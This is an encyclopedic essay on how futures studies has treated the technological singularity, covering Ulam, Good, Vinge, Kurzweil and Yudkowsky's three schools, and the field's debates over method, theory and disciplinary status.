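# The technological singularity within futures studies

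## Futures studies and the idea of a technological singularity

Futures studies is the interdisciplinary study of possible, probable and preferable futures and of the assumptions behind them. Its practitioners work in universities, governments, companies and consultancies, and they disagree about much, including whether the field is an academic discipline. The technological singularity is a hypothesised break in history that would follow from accelerating technology or from greater-than-human intelligence. Its best-known proponents came from mathematics, computing and science fiction, and mostly worked outside futures studies.

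Claims about where history is heading fall within the subject matter of futures studies, whoever makes them. The singularity is an awkward case because one well-known version of it is also a claim that nobody alive today can say much, by any method, about the future beyond a certain point.

### From one future to many

H. G. Wells called for a systematic study of the future in a lecture that he published in 1902. Ossip Flechtheim, a refugee from Germany who was teaching at an American college, coined the name "futurology" in 1943, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Futurology*. Flechtheim's *Futurology* (1972), an essay that the writer Alvin Toffler reprinted in an anthology, left the reader to decide whether the new subject was a science.

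The more lasting part of the essay is a distinction Flechtheim took from the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Mathematical probability applies to classes of similar events, such as the deaths an insurer expects among a million policyholders. A one-off event belongs to no such class, so a forecaster can give only a degree of credibility, meaning how strongly a rational person would believe the claim on all the evidence. Flechtheim's example was the US Supreme Court. A scholar who understands the court can work out a range of likely changes to it, but cannot calculate who will sit there in ten years. A singularity would also be a one-off event, so even an exact-looking percentage attached to it expresses credibility rather than mathematical probability.

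Flechtheim also distinguished between a good forecast and a correct one. A generation before 1914, Friedrich Engels combined several known trends to forecast a long war on two fronts, with stalemate in the west and revolution in Russia, and Flechtheim thought this forecast well founded. He suspected that Wells was lucky when, in 1933, he predicted the start of the Second World War to within a few months, along with the quarrel over Danzig that would set it off.

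*The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World* (Andersson, 2012) describes how Olaf Helmer and Theodore Gordon presented a general theory of prediction in 1964 at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that grew out of American military research. Helmer promised that it would let people handle social and political problems "as confidently as we do with problems in physics and chemistry". The theory relied on the Delphi method, a survey in several rounds. Experts estimate how probable a development is and when it will happen, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They answer anonymously so that rank and force of personality don't influence the group.

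Andersson argues that the method collected intuitions and then treated convergence among them as accuracy. The criticism seems fair, because people who see the majority view before they answer again have a reason to move towards it that is unrelated to the evidence. Helmer and Gordon asked about man-machine symbiosis and about computers becoming the most significant form of intelligence, as well as about nuclear war and mining on the moon. Their questionnaire was one of the field's earliest big ones, and it came a year before the paper that gave the intelligence explosion its name.

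By the late 1960s a second movement had formed in opposition to this work. Its members saw forecasting as a tool of Cold War strategists and wanted to take the future back from them. Andersson describes the dispute as one between the future as an "is", an object that leaves traces for a scientist to find, and the future as a "becoming", something that people make through imagination and will. The critics took the name futures studies. Andersson counts Flechtheim among them as a utopian thinker, but Flechtheim's early essay is more favorable to prediction than this suggests, since he wrote approvingly of the trend forecasts that demographers and pollsters were making.

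The camps disagreed less than their rhetoric suggested. Seefried, a historian of West German futures research, quotes a 1968 press release in which a new research centre, the ZBZ, announced that "a wealth of possible futures exists" and that people could shape them. This echoed an analysis Helmer himself had made in 1967. At least one of the leading forecasters was therefore giving up the idea of a single future at about the same time as his critics.

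According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Futures Studies*, repeated failure weakened the early hope of accurate prediction, and complexity theory then gave a reason for the failures: in an open system, a small disturbance can have large effects that no model would catch. Potts (2018), in *Futurism, Futurology, Future Shock, Climate Change*, describes one set of failed predictions. In 1963 *Playboy* asked twelve eminent science-fiction writers, including Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, to describe life between 1984 and 2000. They expected stations on the moon in the 1970s, three months' paid holiday by 2000 and an end to the need for sleep. Because these were novelists talking at a round table, the episode is weak evidence against Delphi, but it does show how confidently well-informed people could describe a single future.

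Institutions followed, including the World Future Society in 1966. Researchers who first met in Oslo in 1967 founded the World Futures Studies Federation in Paris in 1973, and practitioners set up the Association of Professional Futurists in 2002.

### What different futurists study

The field now covers several kinds of work, which differ in whether they study possible, probable or preferable futures. For a household with an ageing car, the *possible* futures include the engine lasting another five years, failing next week, or no longer mattering because the owner finds a job within walking distance. The *probable* future is narrower. Based on the mileage and the repair bills, a mechanic expects the car to last two more winters. The *preferable* future depends on what the family wants. One person wants an electric car and another would like to live without a car, and more data about the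 engine will not settle their disagreement.

A forecaster tries to predict what will happen, using data and a model or the pooled judgement of experts. A scenario planner describes several possible futures, each as a coherent story, and looks for an action that would work tolerably well in all of them, such as saving money. Herman Kahn developed this technique at RAND for thinking about nuclear war, and large companies later adopted it. In practice it often becomes closer to forecasting, since many business scenarios consist of one "most likely" future with minor variations.

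A third tradition starts from preferences. Its practitioners would help the family agree on how they want to live in ten years' time, then work backwards to the steps that would get them there, a procedure called backcasting. The tradition's founding text is a 1955 work by the Dutch sociologist Fred Polak, who gave the field the term "image of the future". Polak argued that hopeful images of the future preceded or accompanied the great transformations of Western history, from classical Greece to parliamentary democracy. That relation is weak, since it would also hold if the images were symptoms of change rather than causes. But Polak gave futurists a reason to study images of the future whether or not they come true.

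Critical futures studies examines the assumptions themselves. A critical futurist listening to the family would ask why everyone assumed they needed a car, and who benefits from that assumption.

These differences underlie the contrast between forecasting and foresight. Forecasting estimates what will happen and when, often with a date or probability that someone can later check. Foresight is the applied side of the field, which uses scanning, scenarios and similar methods to inform present decisions. A foresight exercise fails if its participants decide no better than they would have without it, which is much harder to measure than whether a forecast was right.

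### Where the idea of a singularity came from

The earliest known use of "singularity" for a break in human history is in an obituary, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann, a mathematician and computing pioneer, about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in the way people live. These trends seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The words are Ulam's paraphrase, with no mention of thinking machines. The sentence just before them is about von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose interest in science.

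In mathematics, "essential singularity" has an exact meaning. Near such a point a function has no limit, finite or infinite, and within any distance of it, however small, the function comes arbitrarily close to every number. A page later Ulam describes von Neumann's forecasts of political events as "a sort of analytic continuation", a technique that extends a function beyond the region where it is already known but cannot extend it to an essential singularity. It is impossible to say whether either man intended the image so precisely. Ulam adds that von Neumann's forecasts of the events leading to the Second World War were mostly right, but that he wrongly expected another calamity almost immediately after it. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) instead traces the metaphor to black holes, whose interior nobody outside can observe.

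The British statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the discussion. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those could design better ones again, and there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

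This is a conditional claim about a mechanism. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that does not affect the conditional claim. His guess that the first such machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" was better, since it at least fits the way engineers build today's most capable systems. He declined to guess about the later machines that other machines would design.

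Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* for a NASA symposium. The paper (Vinge, 1993) named four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. Whichever came first, the result would be a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge thought that writers of technically careful science fiction were the first to feel this. They had once set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead, but now their extrapolations ran into an "opaque wall" in the near future.

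Yet in the same paper, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave the years because a critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising success within the next thirty. He based this range mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Unlike many forecasters, he also described what people would see if he was wrong. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of design, and the machines would be very powerful without ever "waking up".

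The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to its largest audience with *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. He expected human-level artificial intelligence by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, and repeated both dates in a 2024 sequel. According to a reference page on the discussion forum LessWrong, he finds technologies that have improved exponentially, such as computer chips, gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans, and extends their curves until they reach the level a given achievement would need.

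### Three schools and their quarrel over foresight

By then people were using the word "singularity" for several ideas. In a short essay, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished three schools, each with a core claim and a bolder strong claim.

*Accelerating change* is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong claim is also that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a technology will arrive. Yudkowsky also listed Toffler as an advocate, with a question mark. Toffler did more than almost anyone to make futurists known to the public, so his tentative inclusion suggests that futures studies and singularity thinking were related, but not clearly so.

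The *event horizon* school is Vinge's. It holds that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and that minds better than ours would create a different kind of future. The strong form claims that this future is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky illustrated the reasoning with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict its moves would have to play chess at its level.

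A spectator who cannot predict any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will beat a club player, because the spectator knows that it is designed to win. An outcome can be predictable even when the actions leading to it are not, as long as the goal is known. How much a forecaster could still predict beyond the event horizon therefore depends on whether anyone knows the aims of the new intelligence, and Vinge gave no reason to think that anyone would.

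Good's school, to which Yudkowsky assigned himself, is the *intelligence explosion*. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, which can in turn improve intelligence, creating a feedback loop. The strong claim requires each improvement to lead, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as each fission in a nuclear chain reaction must set off more than one other. If that average is *k*, one initial improvement leads to a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ and so on. The total approaches 2 if *k* is 0.5 and 10 if *k* is 0.9. It grows without limit only if *k* is at least 1, and then only until physics or something else intervenes. Good's definition guarantees that an ultraintelligent machine can take some next step, but not that *k* is above 1 or that each step will be quick. The argument needs both for an explosion that people would notice as one.

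Yudkowsky wrote that the three core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. His example was a forecaster who describes 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of components on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This forecast contradicts the event horizon claim, which holds that we can't predict what such minds would do. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion claim, because progress would speed up once machines took over the research, and the old curve would no longer apply.

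So the schools disagree about what can be forecast. If Kurzweil is right, forecasters can legitimately put dates on the singularity and on developments after it, whereas Vinge's view implies that forecasting works only up to the event. Good's argument neither gives nor depends on a date, so a sceptic has to dispute its premises. The conflict is milder in these men's own writings than in Yudkowsky's strong versions of it, because a writer can consistently date an event without describing its aftermath, as Vinge largely did. He did occasionally speculate about the aftermath, suggesting that people might fare much as animals fare among humans and naming extinction as one possibility.

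Vinge's limit would also affect the traditions of futures studies unevenly. It would stop forecasters. It would also undermine scenario planning, which doesn't claim to know which story will come true but does need its scenarios to be plausible, and plausibility depends on the same models of how the world works that Vinge said must be discarded. Critical futurists would be unaffected because they study beliefs that people hold now. Work on preferable futures would survive in part. Vinge thought competition made the singularity inevitable if it was possible, but he also wrote that humans set it off and have "the freedom to establish initial conditions". That freedom is a reason for practical foresight, though he admitted that it may be unclear how best to use it.

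Flechtheim's essay contains an older answer to the same difficulty. He quoted the sociologist Robert MacIver, who held that prediction works only within a relatively closed system and never extends to "sheer novelty". Flechtheim replied that sheer novelty is rarer than it looks, because a factor that enters one system from outside may be an ordinary and predictable part of another. For Kurzweil, superhuman intelligence is predictable in this way, as a product of trends in computing. Vinge could agree that its arrival is predictable and still hold that its consequences would be new to every system people understand.

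Whether a claim about the singularity can be checked depends on which meaning the writer has in mind. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the world was now in the singularity, and that it was part of one continuous exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. His description fits the idea of accelerating change reasonably well, but it is hard to reconcile with Vinge's idea of a point at which all models must be discarded. Testing Vinge's version would require different evidence.

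The same looseness appears in descriptions of the field. According to the survey of futures studies in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the singularity is the most extreme of the high-technology images of the future, and Kurzweil's 2005 book makes the best case yet for its plausibility. But plausibility is a standard for scenarios and hypotheses, and people can hold an image of the future and act on it even if it isn't plausible.

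The standard for judging the singularity in futures studies should therefore depend on whether it is presented as a forecast, a scenario, an image of the future, an ideology or a hypothesis. A forecast needs a date or a probability, and a definition precise enough for someone to check it later. A scenario has to be internally consistent and useful to someone making a decision. An image of the future should be judged by who holds it and what they do because of it. A critic who calls the singularity an ideology needs to explain the interests and assumptions behind it, but can do so without settling whether the event will happen. A hypothesis should be judged by its premises and the evidence for them, which in Good's case means showing that each generation of machines would make the next one easier to build.

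## The dispute over whether futures studies is a discipline

Members of a discipline can reject work that fails a shared standard. Physicists, for example, reject designs for perpetual motion machines because they share a theory that rules them out, and their journals and examiners apply it. Futurists could reject work on the singularity in the same way only if they shared a standard for judging it and someone had the authority to apply that standard. They have argued for decades about whether either condition is met.

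### The exchange of 2010

In 2010 the journal *Futures* published *The Namesake*, an article by the cultural critic Ziauddin Sardar about what to call the field, along with several replies. Sardar (2010) compared the rival names, including "futurology" and "foresight", and preferred "futures studies" because it emphasises plurality and diversity. He thought futurists had forgotten their subject's history, and so had an identity crisis and kept reinventing the subject to little purpose.

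Sardar also proposed four laws. Futures studies are *wicked*, because they deal mostly with complex, interconnected problems. They are *MAD*, or Mutually Assured Diversity, a play on the Cold War doctrine of mutually assured destruction. They are *sceptical*, because they question dominant assumptions, and *futureless*, because any good they do comes largely in the present. These laws are closer to a code of conduct than to laws of nature, since a futurist can break one without refuting it.

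The idea that futures studies are futureless follows from Sardar's view of knowledge. *Evolution of futures studies* (Kuosa, 2011) quotes a passage in which Sardar argued that forecasts and scenarios suggest a limited number of possibilities and give no knowledge of the future itself. He was criticizing Pentti Malaska, a Finnish futurist who had asked in what sense knowledge of the future could be a proper scientific field alongside physics or history. Sardar called this technocratic determinism and said it was common among Finnish futurists. Kuosa, also a Finnish futurist, conceded in a footnote that this was partly true.

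Singularity thinking conflicts with some of Sardar's laws but might satisfy another. A single event that overtakes every culture at once is about as far from mutually assured diversity as a future can be, and a sceptical futurist should question the assumption that technology must keep accelerating. If futures work bears fruit in the present, however, a 2005 forecast of a singularity in 2045 might have been good futures work provided it improved what people thought or did, almost regardless of whether the date was right.

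The American bibliographer Michael Marien (2010), in *Futures-thinking and identity*, accepted the name but denied that it referred to a field, a discipline or even a discourse. He thought the deeper problem was to say who "we" are. He revived his 1985 classification of futurists into twelve types. Only a handful are generalists who try to put the whole picture together. More are futurists who specialise in one or two sectors, and still more are specialists in something else who borrow a method such as Delphi. The largest group are "closet futurists", who think about the future, often very well, but do not identify with futures studies. In Kuosa's summary of the scheme, the management writer Peter Drucker is a closet futurist, and Sardar is a "multi-identity futurist" whose recent books on culture don't mention that he is a futurist. Another type, the "pseudo-futurist", uses futurist vocabulary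 but lacks insight.

Good and Vinge would fit well among the closet futurists. If Marien is right, many of the people who matter most to the field don't belong to it, so futurists can't exclude singularity thinking on the grounds that its writers are outsiders. His argument shows less about whether the field has shared standards. Many people who use statistics call themselves biologists or economists, but statistics is still a discipline because its users largely agree on what counts as a mistake. The way futurists describe themselves can't establish whether they have that kind of agreement.

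Samet's reply, *Futurists and their schools* (2010), sorts futurists into five schools by subject: environmental and geosciences; infrastructure and engineering; social, political and economic science; human life, mind and information science; and business and management. The singularity could fit under engineering or under mind and information science. Samet also forecast that futures research might become part of complexity science by 2050.

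Another contributor, Bruce Tonn, enjoyed the disorder. In the passage Kuosa quotes, Tonn wondered whether futurists had a field or were just people using any available tool to help humanity survive. He suggested that they might be "the new shamans", using trend analyses and scenarios instead of chants and potions.

Seventeen years earlier, in the same year as Vinge's paper, Sardar (1993) had written in *Colonising the future* that futures studies was "not a fully fledged discipline", because universities did not routinely teach it as they taught physics or theology, although it had methods, journals, a community of scholars, recognised authorities and classics. He expected it to become a discipline in time, and feared that it would then be one more academic instrument for marginalising non-Western cultures, as anthropology and development studies had been.

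In Sardar's account, scholars build reputations by citing one another, and counts of which authors are cited together then come to define the field. Newcomers learn whom to read from bibliographies and anthologies. His main example was *Future Survey*, an abstracting service that Marien edited. It drew on more than 250 journals and 150 publishers, but only in English, and Marien acknowledged that most of the authors and problems it covered were American. The four bibliographies in the first issue of *Unesco Future Scan*, supposedly a global guide, together had one entry by a non-Western writer.

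Two reference works are good evidence that the field's gatekeepers had a narrow view, but weaker evidence that becoming a discipline must narrow a field, because a discipline can also adopt rules against narrowness. Still, Sardar's account explains how an idea could be famous elsewhere but missing from the field's literature.

Judged by its institutions, futures studies has long been a discipline. *The Story of Futures Studies* (Kristóf and Nováky, 2023) dates its general acceptance as an academic discipline to the 1960s and its maturity to the 1990s. It cites the founding of two leading journals in 1968 and 1969, a doctoral programme at the University of Massachusetts in 1969, a master's degree in Texas in 1975, and a literature of more than a hundred thousand items. Kuosa, looking at many of the same institutions, complained that almost anyone could call themselves a futurist, since the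 profession had hardly any formal education and no defined qualifications. Both descriptions can be true, because a university can teach a subject whose practitioners don't agree on what makes a piece of work bad. Futures studies would need that agreement to exclude the singularity.

### The resistance to theory

A more recent dispute is about why that agreement is missing. In *The resistance to scientific theory in futures and foresight*, Fergnani and Chermack (2021) blamed futurists for the field's failure to join the social-scientific establishment. They argued that the field's norms, beliefs and ideas about knowledge discourage people from building scientific theory. They traced this resistance to nine related reasons and criticised attitudes such as "the enjoyment of being outliers". They proposed separate remedies for authors, journal editors and practitioners.

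*Theory of and within foresight* had already made this complaint, reporting from experience of refereeing that most foresight work has only weak links to theory. Scholars had proposed systems theory, innovation studies or critical futures studies as a foundation, apparently with little effect on the mainstream. Fergnani and Chermack took management and organisation research as their model and wanted a theory that would explain why, how, when and where foresight works in organisations. Such a theory might include the claim that scenario workshops change a company's investments only when the people who control the budget take part, which researchers could test by comparing companies.

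A theory of that kind is about futurists and their clients, so it has no bearing on whether machines will design better machines. Researchers in a field made up entirely of such theories could study whether directors who had worked through a singularity scenario made different decisions from directors who had not. The programme would exclude forecasts of the singularity, population or energy use, because these are claims about the world rather than about foresight.

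Ten experts wrote commentaries, and Fergnani and Chermack replied to them. Minkkinen (2021), in *Rigor and diversity in the futures field*, welcomed the demand for rigour but questioned using management research as the point of reference. He proposed adding historical institutionalism, which studies how past choices about rules and organisations constrain later ones, and science and technology studies, which examines how scientists and engineers produce knowledge within a society. He also pointed out that the field covers phenomena at different levels of complexity, which may need theories at different levels.

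The choice of model affects which questions researchers ask about the singularity. A management scholar would ask what use a singularity scenario is to a firm. Someone trained in science and technology studies would ask who promotes the idea, who funds the work and what governments do because of it. These questions are close to those of critical futures studies.

Hodgkinson (2021), in *Why appealing to the virtues of scientific theory (and method) is necessary*, agreed that the field needed theory, but observed that management studies and applied psychology have the same gulf between academics and practitioners. When he encouraged futurists in a keynote speech to draw on the behavioural sciences, an eminent participant's reaction shocked him and much of the audience, and he had to repeat that he was not criticising anyone's work. If management researchers have struggled to get managers to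 use their findings, futurists who copy them may win academic respectability without changing how consultants work. Hodgkinson preferred to treat foresight as a design problem for researchers and practitioners to work on together.

Rowland and Spaniol (2021), in *The reception of theory in futures and foresight*, pointed out that Fergnani and Chermack had relied on two articles from a 1995 exchange in *Administrative Science Quarterly* about the nature of theory, but had left out the third. In that article, the sociologist Paul DiMaggio held that there is more than one kind of good theory. Scholars in management, the field that futurists were supposed to imitate, therefore disagreed about what makes a good theory. Cairns (2021), in *Resistance to hegemony in theorising scenario methods*, responded with what he called a manifesto.

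The dispute has since merged with the older one. In *Explaining and critiquing the postnormal* (2023), Fergnani warned against ideologies in the field. The warning was aimed at the postnormal approach, which Sardar had championed. That approach starts from problems too uncertain and contested for conventional science to resolve.

### The charge of pseudoscience

The harshest view from outside the field is that all futures studies is pseudoscience, guesswork presented as research. Futurists have given this view some support. Kuosa describes fortune-telling, from shamans to astrologers, as the first paradigm of futures studies, though he does so to say that the modern field rejects its belief in a fixed future that experts can see.

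Philosophers of science tend to object that futures studies is redundant rather than fraudulent. *Can Individual Sciences Map the Futures?* (2023), a post on a University of Turku blog, answers a criticism that its author has received from a referee with every submission to a philosophy of science journal. Roughly, the criticism is that scientists already study the possible outcomes in their own domains. Climate scientists can project the climate and demographers can project the population, so a separate field would have nothing to do.

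The post replies that someone has to decide whose ideas go into a scenario, because scientists within a domain disagree, and that studying the futures most worth studying is a different kind of project from working in a single domain. The singularity supports this reply fairly well, because computer scientists, economists, neuroscientists and political scientists each hold part of the relevant evidence, and none of their fields covers the whole question. Any need for a field that specialises in the future would come from questions like this.

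*Pseudoscience* also invites a comparison with astrology, which appears several times in another Turku post, *Intellectual Unity in Science* (2022). The post looks for something that all futures research shares and finds little. Some futurists want to understand possible and desirable futures, while others want to improve the way people think about the future. A common goal would not be enough anyway, since astrology and cognitive psychology both try to understand human behaviour. The objects of study vary as much as those of military history and the history of emotions, and the same method could serve a global company or a marginalised group. The field has few theories, and Fergnani and Chermack's programme could supply some only by removing so many of the field's central parts that it would no longer be the same field.

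According to the post, research comes in packages, or "ecosystems", of methods, goals and theories. One example is causal layered analysis, a method that the futurist Sohail Inayatullah developed. The analyst starts with the visible events and complaints around an issue, then works down through its social causes and the worldview behind them to the underlying myths and metaphors. The goal is to open up alternative futures, and the theory is that deep structures of knowledge limit what people can imagine. Both justify the method when someone criticizes it alone, so a reformer can't fix the field one component at a time.

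Kurzweil's work is just as complete an ecosystem. Its goal is to date future developments, its objects are measures of technological performance, its method is to extend curves, and its theory is that technological change feeds on itself. Futurists cannot fairly dismiss it for offering no alternative futures, because it never aimed to offer them. To reject it fairly, they would have to show, with evidence about technology and history, that nobody can date future developments.

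However, internal coherence does little to show that futures studies is a discipline. Astrology is also coherent, and the post can dismiss it only by assuming that it doesn't work. A field that judged research by its coherence would have no answer to the charge of pseudoscience.

According to the post, futures researchers are minimally united by the assumption that future possibilities are real and by a practised sense of how claims about the future go wrong, much as historians know how their sources can mislead. Singularity writers share the assumption, but they vary greatly in how aware they are of the difficulties. Vinge, who described an opaque wall across the future, may have been more aware of them than most futurists.

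Virmajoki's *The shining*, published in *Futures* in 2026, offers a stricter standard. On his account, a method is justified relative to a goal, so the lack of precise forecasts is no argument against causal layered analysis. But a method must be useful for its goal to be justified, and researchers still have to provide evidence. If an analyst extracts a myth from a set of interviews, Virmajoki asks how anyone knows that the myth shapes what those people expect. He raises similar questions about integral futures, an approach that tries to combine many perspectives in one framework. Its advocates say that a method works only as well as the practitioner's level of personal development allows. Virmajoki asks how they identify the levels, and what follows if someone at the wrong level gets useful results.

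Virmajoki also explains that philosophers have mostly stopped looking for a single criterion that distinguishes science from non-science, such as Popper's rule that a scientific claim must be open to refutation, because no general criterion fit the variety of what scientists do. This makes it hard to show that futures studies as a whole is or isn't pseudoscience. The singularity is also hard to judge as a single idea, since a poor argument for one version of it doesn't discredit the others.

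### Five tests of rigour

The nearest thing the field has to an official standard covers only modelling work. *Guiding principles for modelling-based papers published in Futures* (2026), by Derbyshire, Beard and colleagues on the journal's editorial team, lists six principles: transparency, reflexivity, inclusivity, complexity rather than mere complicatedness, relevance over precision, and contribution. The editors want authors to combine models with other ways of exploring the future, and they say that models are not necessarily neutral.

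The guidance and the earlier disputes suggest five tests that a piece of futures work might have to pass. Fergnani and Chermack care most about explicit theory and empirically testable claims. Virmajoki and the editors of *Futures* want a transparent method. Sardar calls for plural alternatives in his law of diversity, and his scepticism leads him to ask that futurists examine their assumptions. Slaughter, who ranks futures work by its depth, gives particular weight to this last test. The table applies the tests to two common products of the field.

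| Test | What it asks | A dated forecast | A set of scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testable claims | Could events show that the work was wrong? | Yes, if the forecaster defines the event | Seldom |
| Explicit theory | Does the author explain why one thing should lead to another? | Sometimes; a curve alone is not a theory | Sometimes, within each story |
| Transparent method | Could someone else retrace the steps? | Yes, if the data and the model are public | Only with a good record of who chose what |
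| Plural alternatives | Does the work keep several different futures in view? | No | Yes |
| Examined assumptions | Does the author question the values and worldview behind the work? | Possible, but nothing in the format requires it | Possible, but many business scenarios skip it |

The demand for testable claims conflicts with the demand for plural alternatives, and better work would not remove the conflict. Suppose a forecast says that superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every domain, will exist by the end of 2045. With an agreed definition, the forecast will be plainly true or false on 1 January 2046. It is testable because it rules out other futures, which the demand for plural alternatives forbids. A set of four scenarios might instead have superintelligence arriving by 2035, arriving by 2060, never arriving, or falling under a worldwide ban. One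 of them will look roughly right whatever happens, so hardly any event could count against the set. Virmajoki describes this as a familiar tension in practice, with futurists offering several scenarios and policy-makers asking for one reliable forecast.

A forecaster can keep several futures open and still commit to something by assigning probabilities, such as a 20 per cent chance that superintelligence arrives by 2035, a 30 per cent chance that it arrives between then and 2060, and a 50 per cent chance that it arrives later or never. But if superintelligence arrives in 2034, the forecast isn't refuted, because it gave that outcome a 20 per cent chance. Critics can test only the forecaster's record, by checking whether events that she rated at 20 per cent happen about one time in five. A singularity, as a one-off event, adds a single entry to that record. The percentages also wouldn't satisfy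 Sardar, because they spread the forecast over several dates for the same event, whereas he had in mind a diversity of cultures and of what they want.

Testability also conflicts with the purpose of much futures work, which is to change what happens. Derbyshire and colleagues give the example of the coronavirus pandemic, when models showed the virus spreading rapidly if nobody acted. Governments used the models to justify strict quarantines, which kept the modelled outcome from happening. Similarly, a forecast of a dangerous intelligence explosion might turn out false because it persuaded governments to prevent one. But anyone with a failed forecast can claim to have changed the outcome. A forecaster can guard against this by stating beforehand which actions would prevent the predicted outcome, as the pandemic modellers did by describing what would happen without restrictions.

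Dependence on past data is a further problem because many statistical models assume stationarity, meaning that the average, variability and other statistical properties of a series stay the same over time. If a stationary series ran for 200 years, a researcher could estimate the model from any 50-year stretch and get about the same result. When society or technology has changed during the series, different stretches give different estimates and therefore different forecasts. Derbyshire and colleagues think this makes accurate forecasting nearly impossible. A singularity would be an extreme change, so a model that relies on stable relations in past data is least reliable for forecasting one, even if its method is fully transparent.

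The editors say that futures studies is about exploring alternatives rather than forecasting accurately. An article whose only result was a date for the singularity would therefore fit badly in *Futures*, even if its model were carefully documented. A forecasting journal could reasonably take the opposite view. If Popper was right that nobody can predict the course of history scientifically, even a forecast that gets the date right may have had no scientific basis.

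Developing explicit theory also conflicts with examining assumptions. A theorist has to hold some assumptions fixed to derive a prediction, while a critic questions them, so doing one task well does not complete the other. Good's argument, for instance, assumes that intelligence is something a machine can have more of and then apply to designing machines. The argument depends on this assumption, but a critical futurist would ask where this view of intelligence came from.

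### Where the surveys put the singularity

Surveys of the field show what its members treat as part of it, whatever their official standards. Kuosa, whose classification is the most ambitious, reviews half a dozen earlier schemes, including one by the Finnish futurist Mika Mannermaa. Mannermaa expected an evolutionary paradigm to follow the descriptive and scenario paradigms, but it never became dominant. Kuosa attributes this to the difficulty of the approach, a shortage of money for new methods, and its promoters' failure to build models that brought complexity research into futures research. He admits that in Thomas Kuhn's strict sense a science can have only one paradigm at a time, so he uses the word loosely to mean the prevailing mindset of an era.

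Kuosa's first paradigm is the ancient tradition of prediction, in which the future already exists and priests, oracles or astrologers can see it. The second began in the US military after the Second World War. Its practitioners treat the future as undetermined, draw on evidence from other disciplines, and try to plan for or control what comes. Kuosa thinks a third paradigm may be emerging, in which futurists give up the wish for control, accept paradox and sudden internal change, and reason from surprising observations to new hypotheses.

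The singularity does not appear in the scheme. Kuosa comes closest to it in his notes on a speech that David Snowden, a specialist in complexity and management, gave at a symposium in Singapore in March 2010. Snowden listed errors in Western thinking about control, including the belief that superintelligent computers would manage the world's complexity and make predictions. He said this was not going to happen because computers could hardly ever overtake a brain so complex and so little understood. This argument is weak because engineers don't need to understand the brain to build a machine that outperforms it, just as they didn't need to understand birds completely to build aircraft that fly faster. Developments since 2010 have also given reason to doubt Snowden's prediction.

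Kuosa's categories could accommodate singularity thinking, but would divide it among different paradigms. Kurzweil's curves resemble the trend extrapolation of the second paradigm's early years. Vinge's claim that existing models will fail has more in common with the third paradigm, whose adherents expect sudden change from within a system. A hostile critic might even assign the more devout believers to the first paradigm, since they treat a future event as settled and look for signs of it. That criticism would apply to the believers and would not affect Good's argument.

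The 2023 review by Kristóf and Nováky also omits the singularity. It gives one sentence to Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), describing it as probably the most transformational approach to the effects of information technology on humanity, but does not explain what Kurzweil expected to happen. Near the end, the review lists artificial intelligence among the topics for future research and cautions that current techniques may do well at short-term forecasts but mislead over longer periods.

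Kristóf and Nováky's choice of sources helps to explain the gap. They searched a publications database in English for reviews and histories of futures studies, took the first thousand results, ranked them by citations and by Google Scholar position, and filtered the leading items down to 23. They also added prominent older books, and they acknowledge that the search missed work in Spanish, Chinese and French. An idea was likely to reach their article only if earlier reviewers had treated it as part of the field. Sardar had complained about the same process thirty years earlier, saying that each guide to the literature passes on the limits of the last.

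Kristóf and Nováky also write that scientific futures studies had broken away from utopias, prophecies, science fiction and mystical ideas by the 1960s. Vinge came to the singularity partly through science fiction, and its critics often call it a prophecy. By Kristóf and Nováky's account, then, decades before Vinge's paper the field had already excluded the kind of writing in which the idea developed. They don't apply this point to the singularity, and an idea's origin in fiction is not evidence for or against it.

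A 2019 bibliometric study by Fergnani grouped fifty years of articles from ten leading journals into six clusters: corporate foresight, past and futures, humanity at a threshold, the environmental future, postnormality and complexity, and technological trends. Articles on the singularity might belong in the clusters on technology or humanity's threshold, but they were evidently not numerous or distinct enough to form their own cluster.

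A 2024 review in the *European Journal of Futures Research* finally includes the singularity. It lists artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work humans can do, among the topics for future research, and presents the singularity as a significant question that AGI raises. In one short paragraph, the review calls the singularity hypothetical, describes the critical point as inevitable, and reports Kurzweil's expectation that it will come before 2045. It mentions no other predicted date and no one who doubts that the singularity will happen.

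The wording of that passage has also changed. In 2023, Kristóf and Nováky wrote that artificial intelligence, machine learning, big data and robotics increasingly influence life in the twenty-first century. The 2024 review says almost the same about AGI, and applies the earlier caution about short-term forecasts to current "AGI" techniques. A reader could easily conclude that general intelligence was already in everyday use by 2024, and that only the singularity remained for futurists to study.

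## The singularity as one of Dator's four futures

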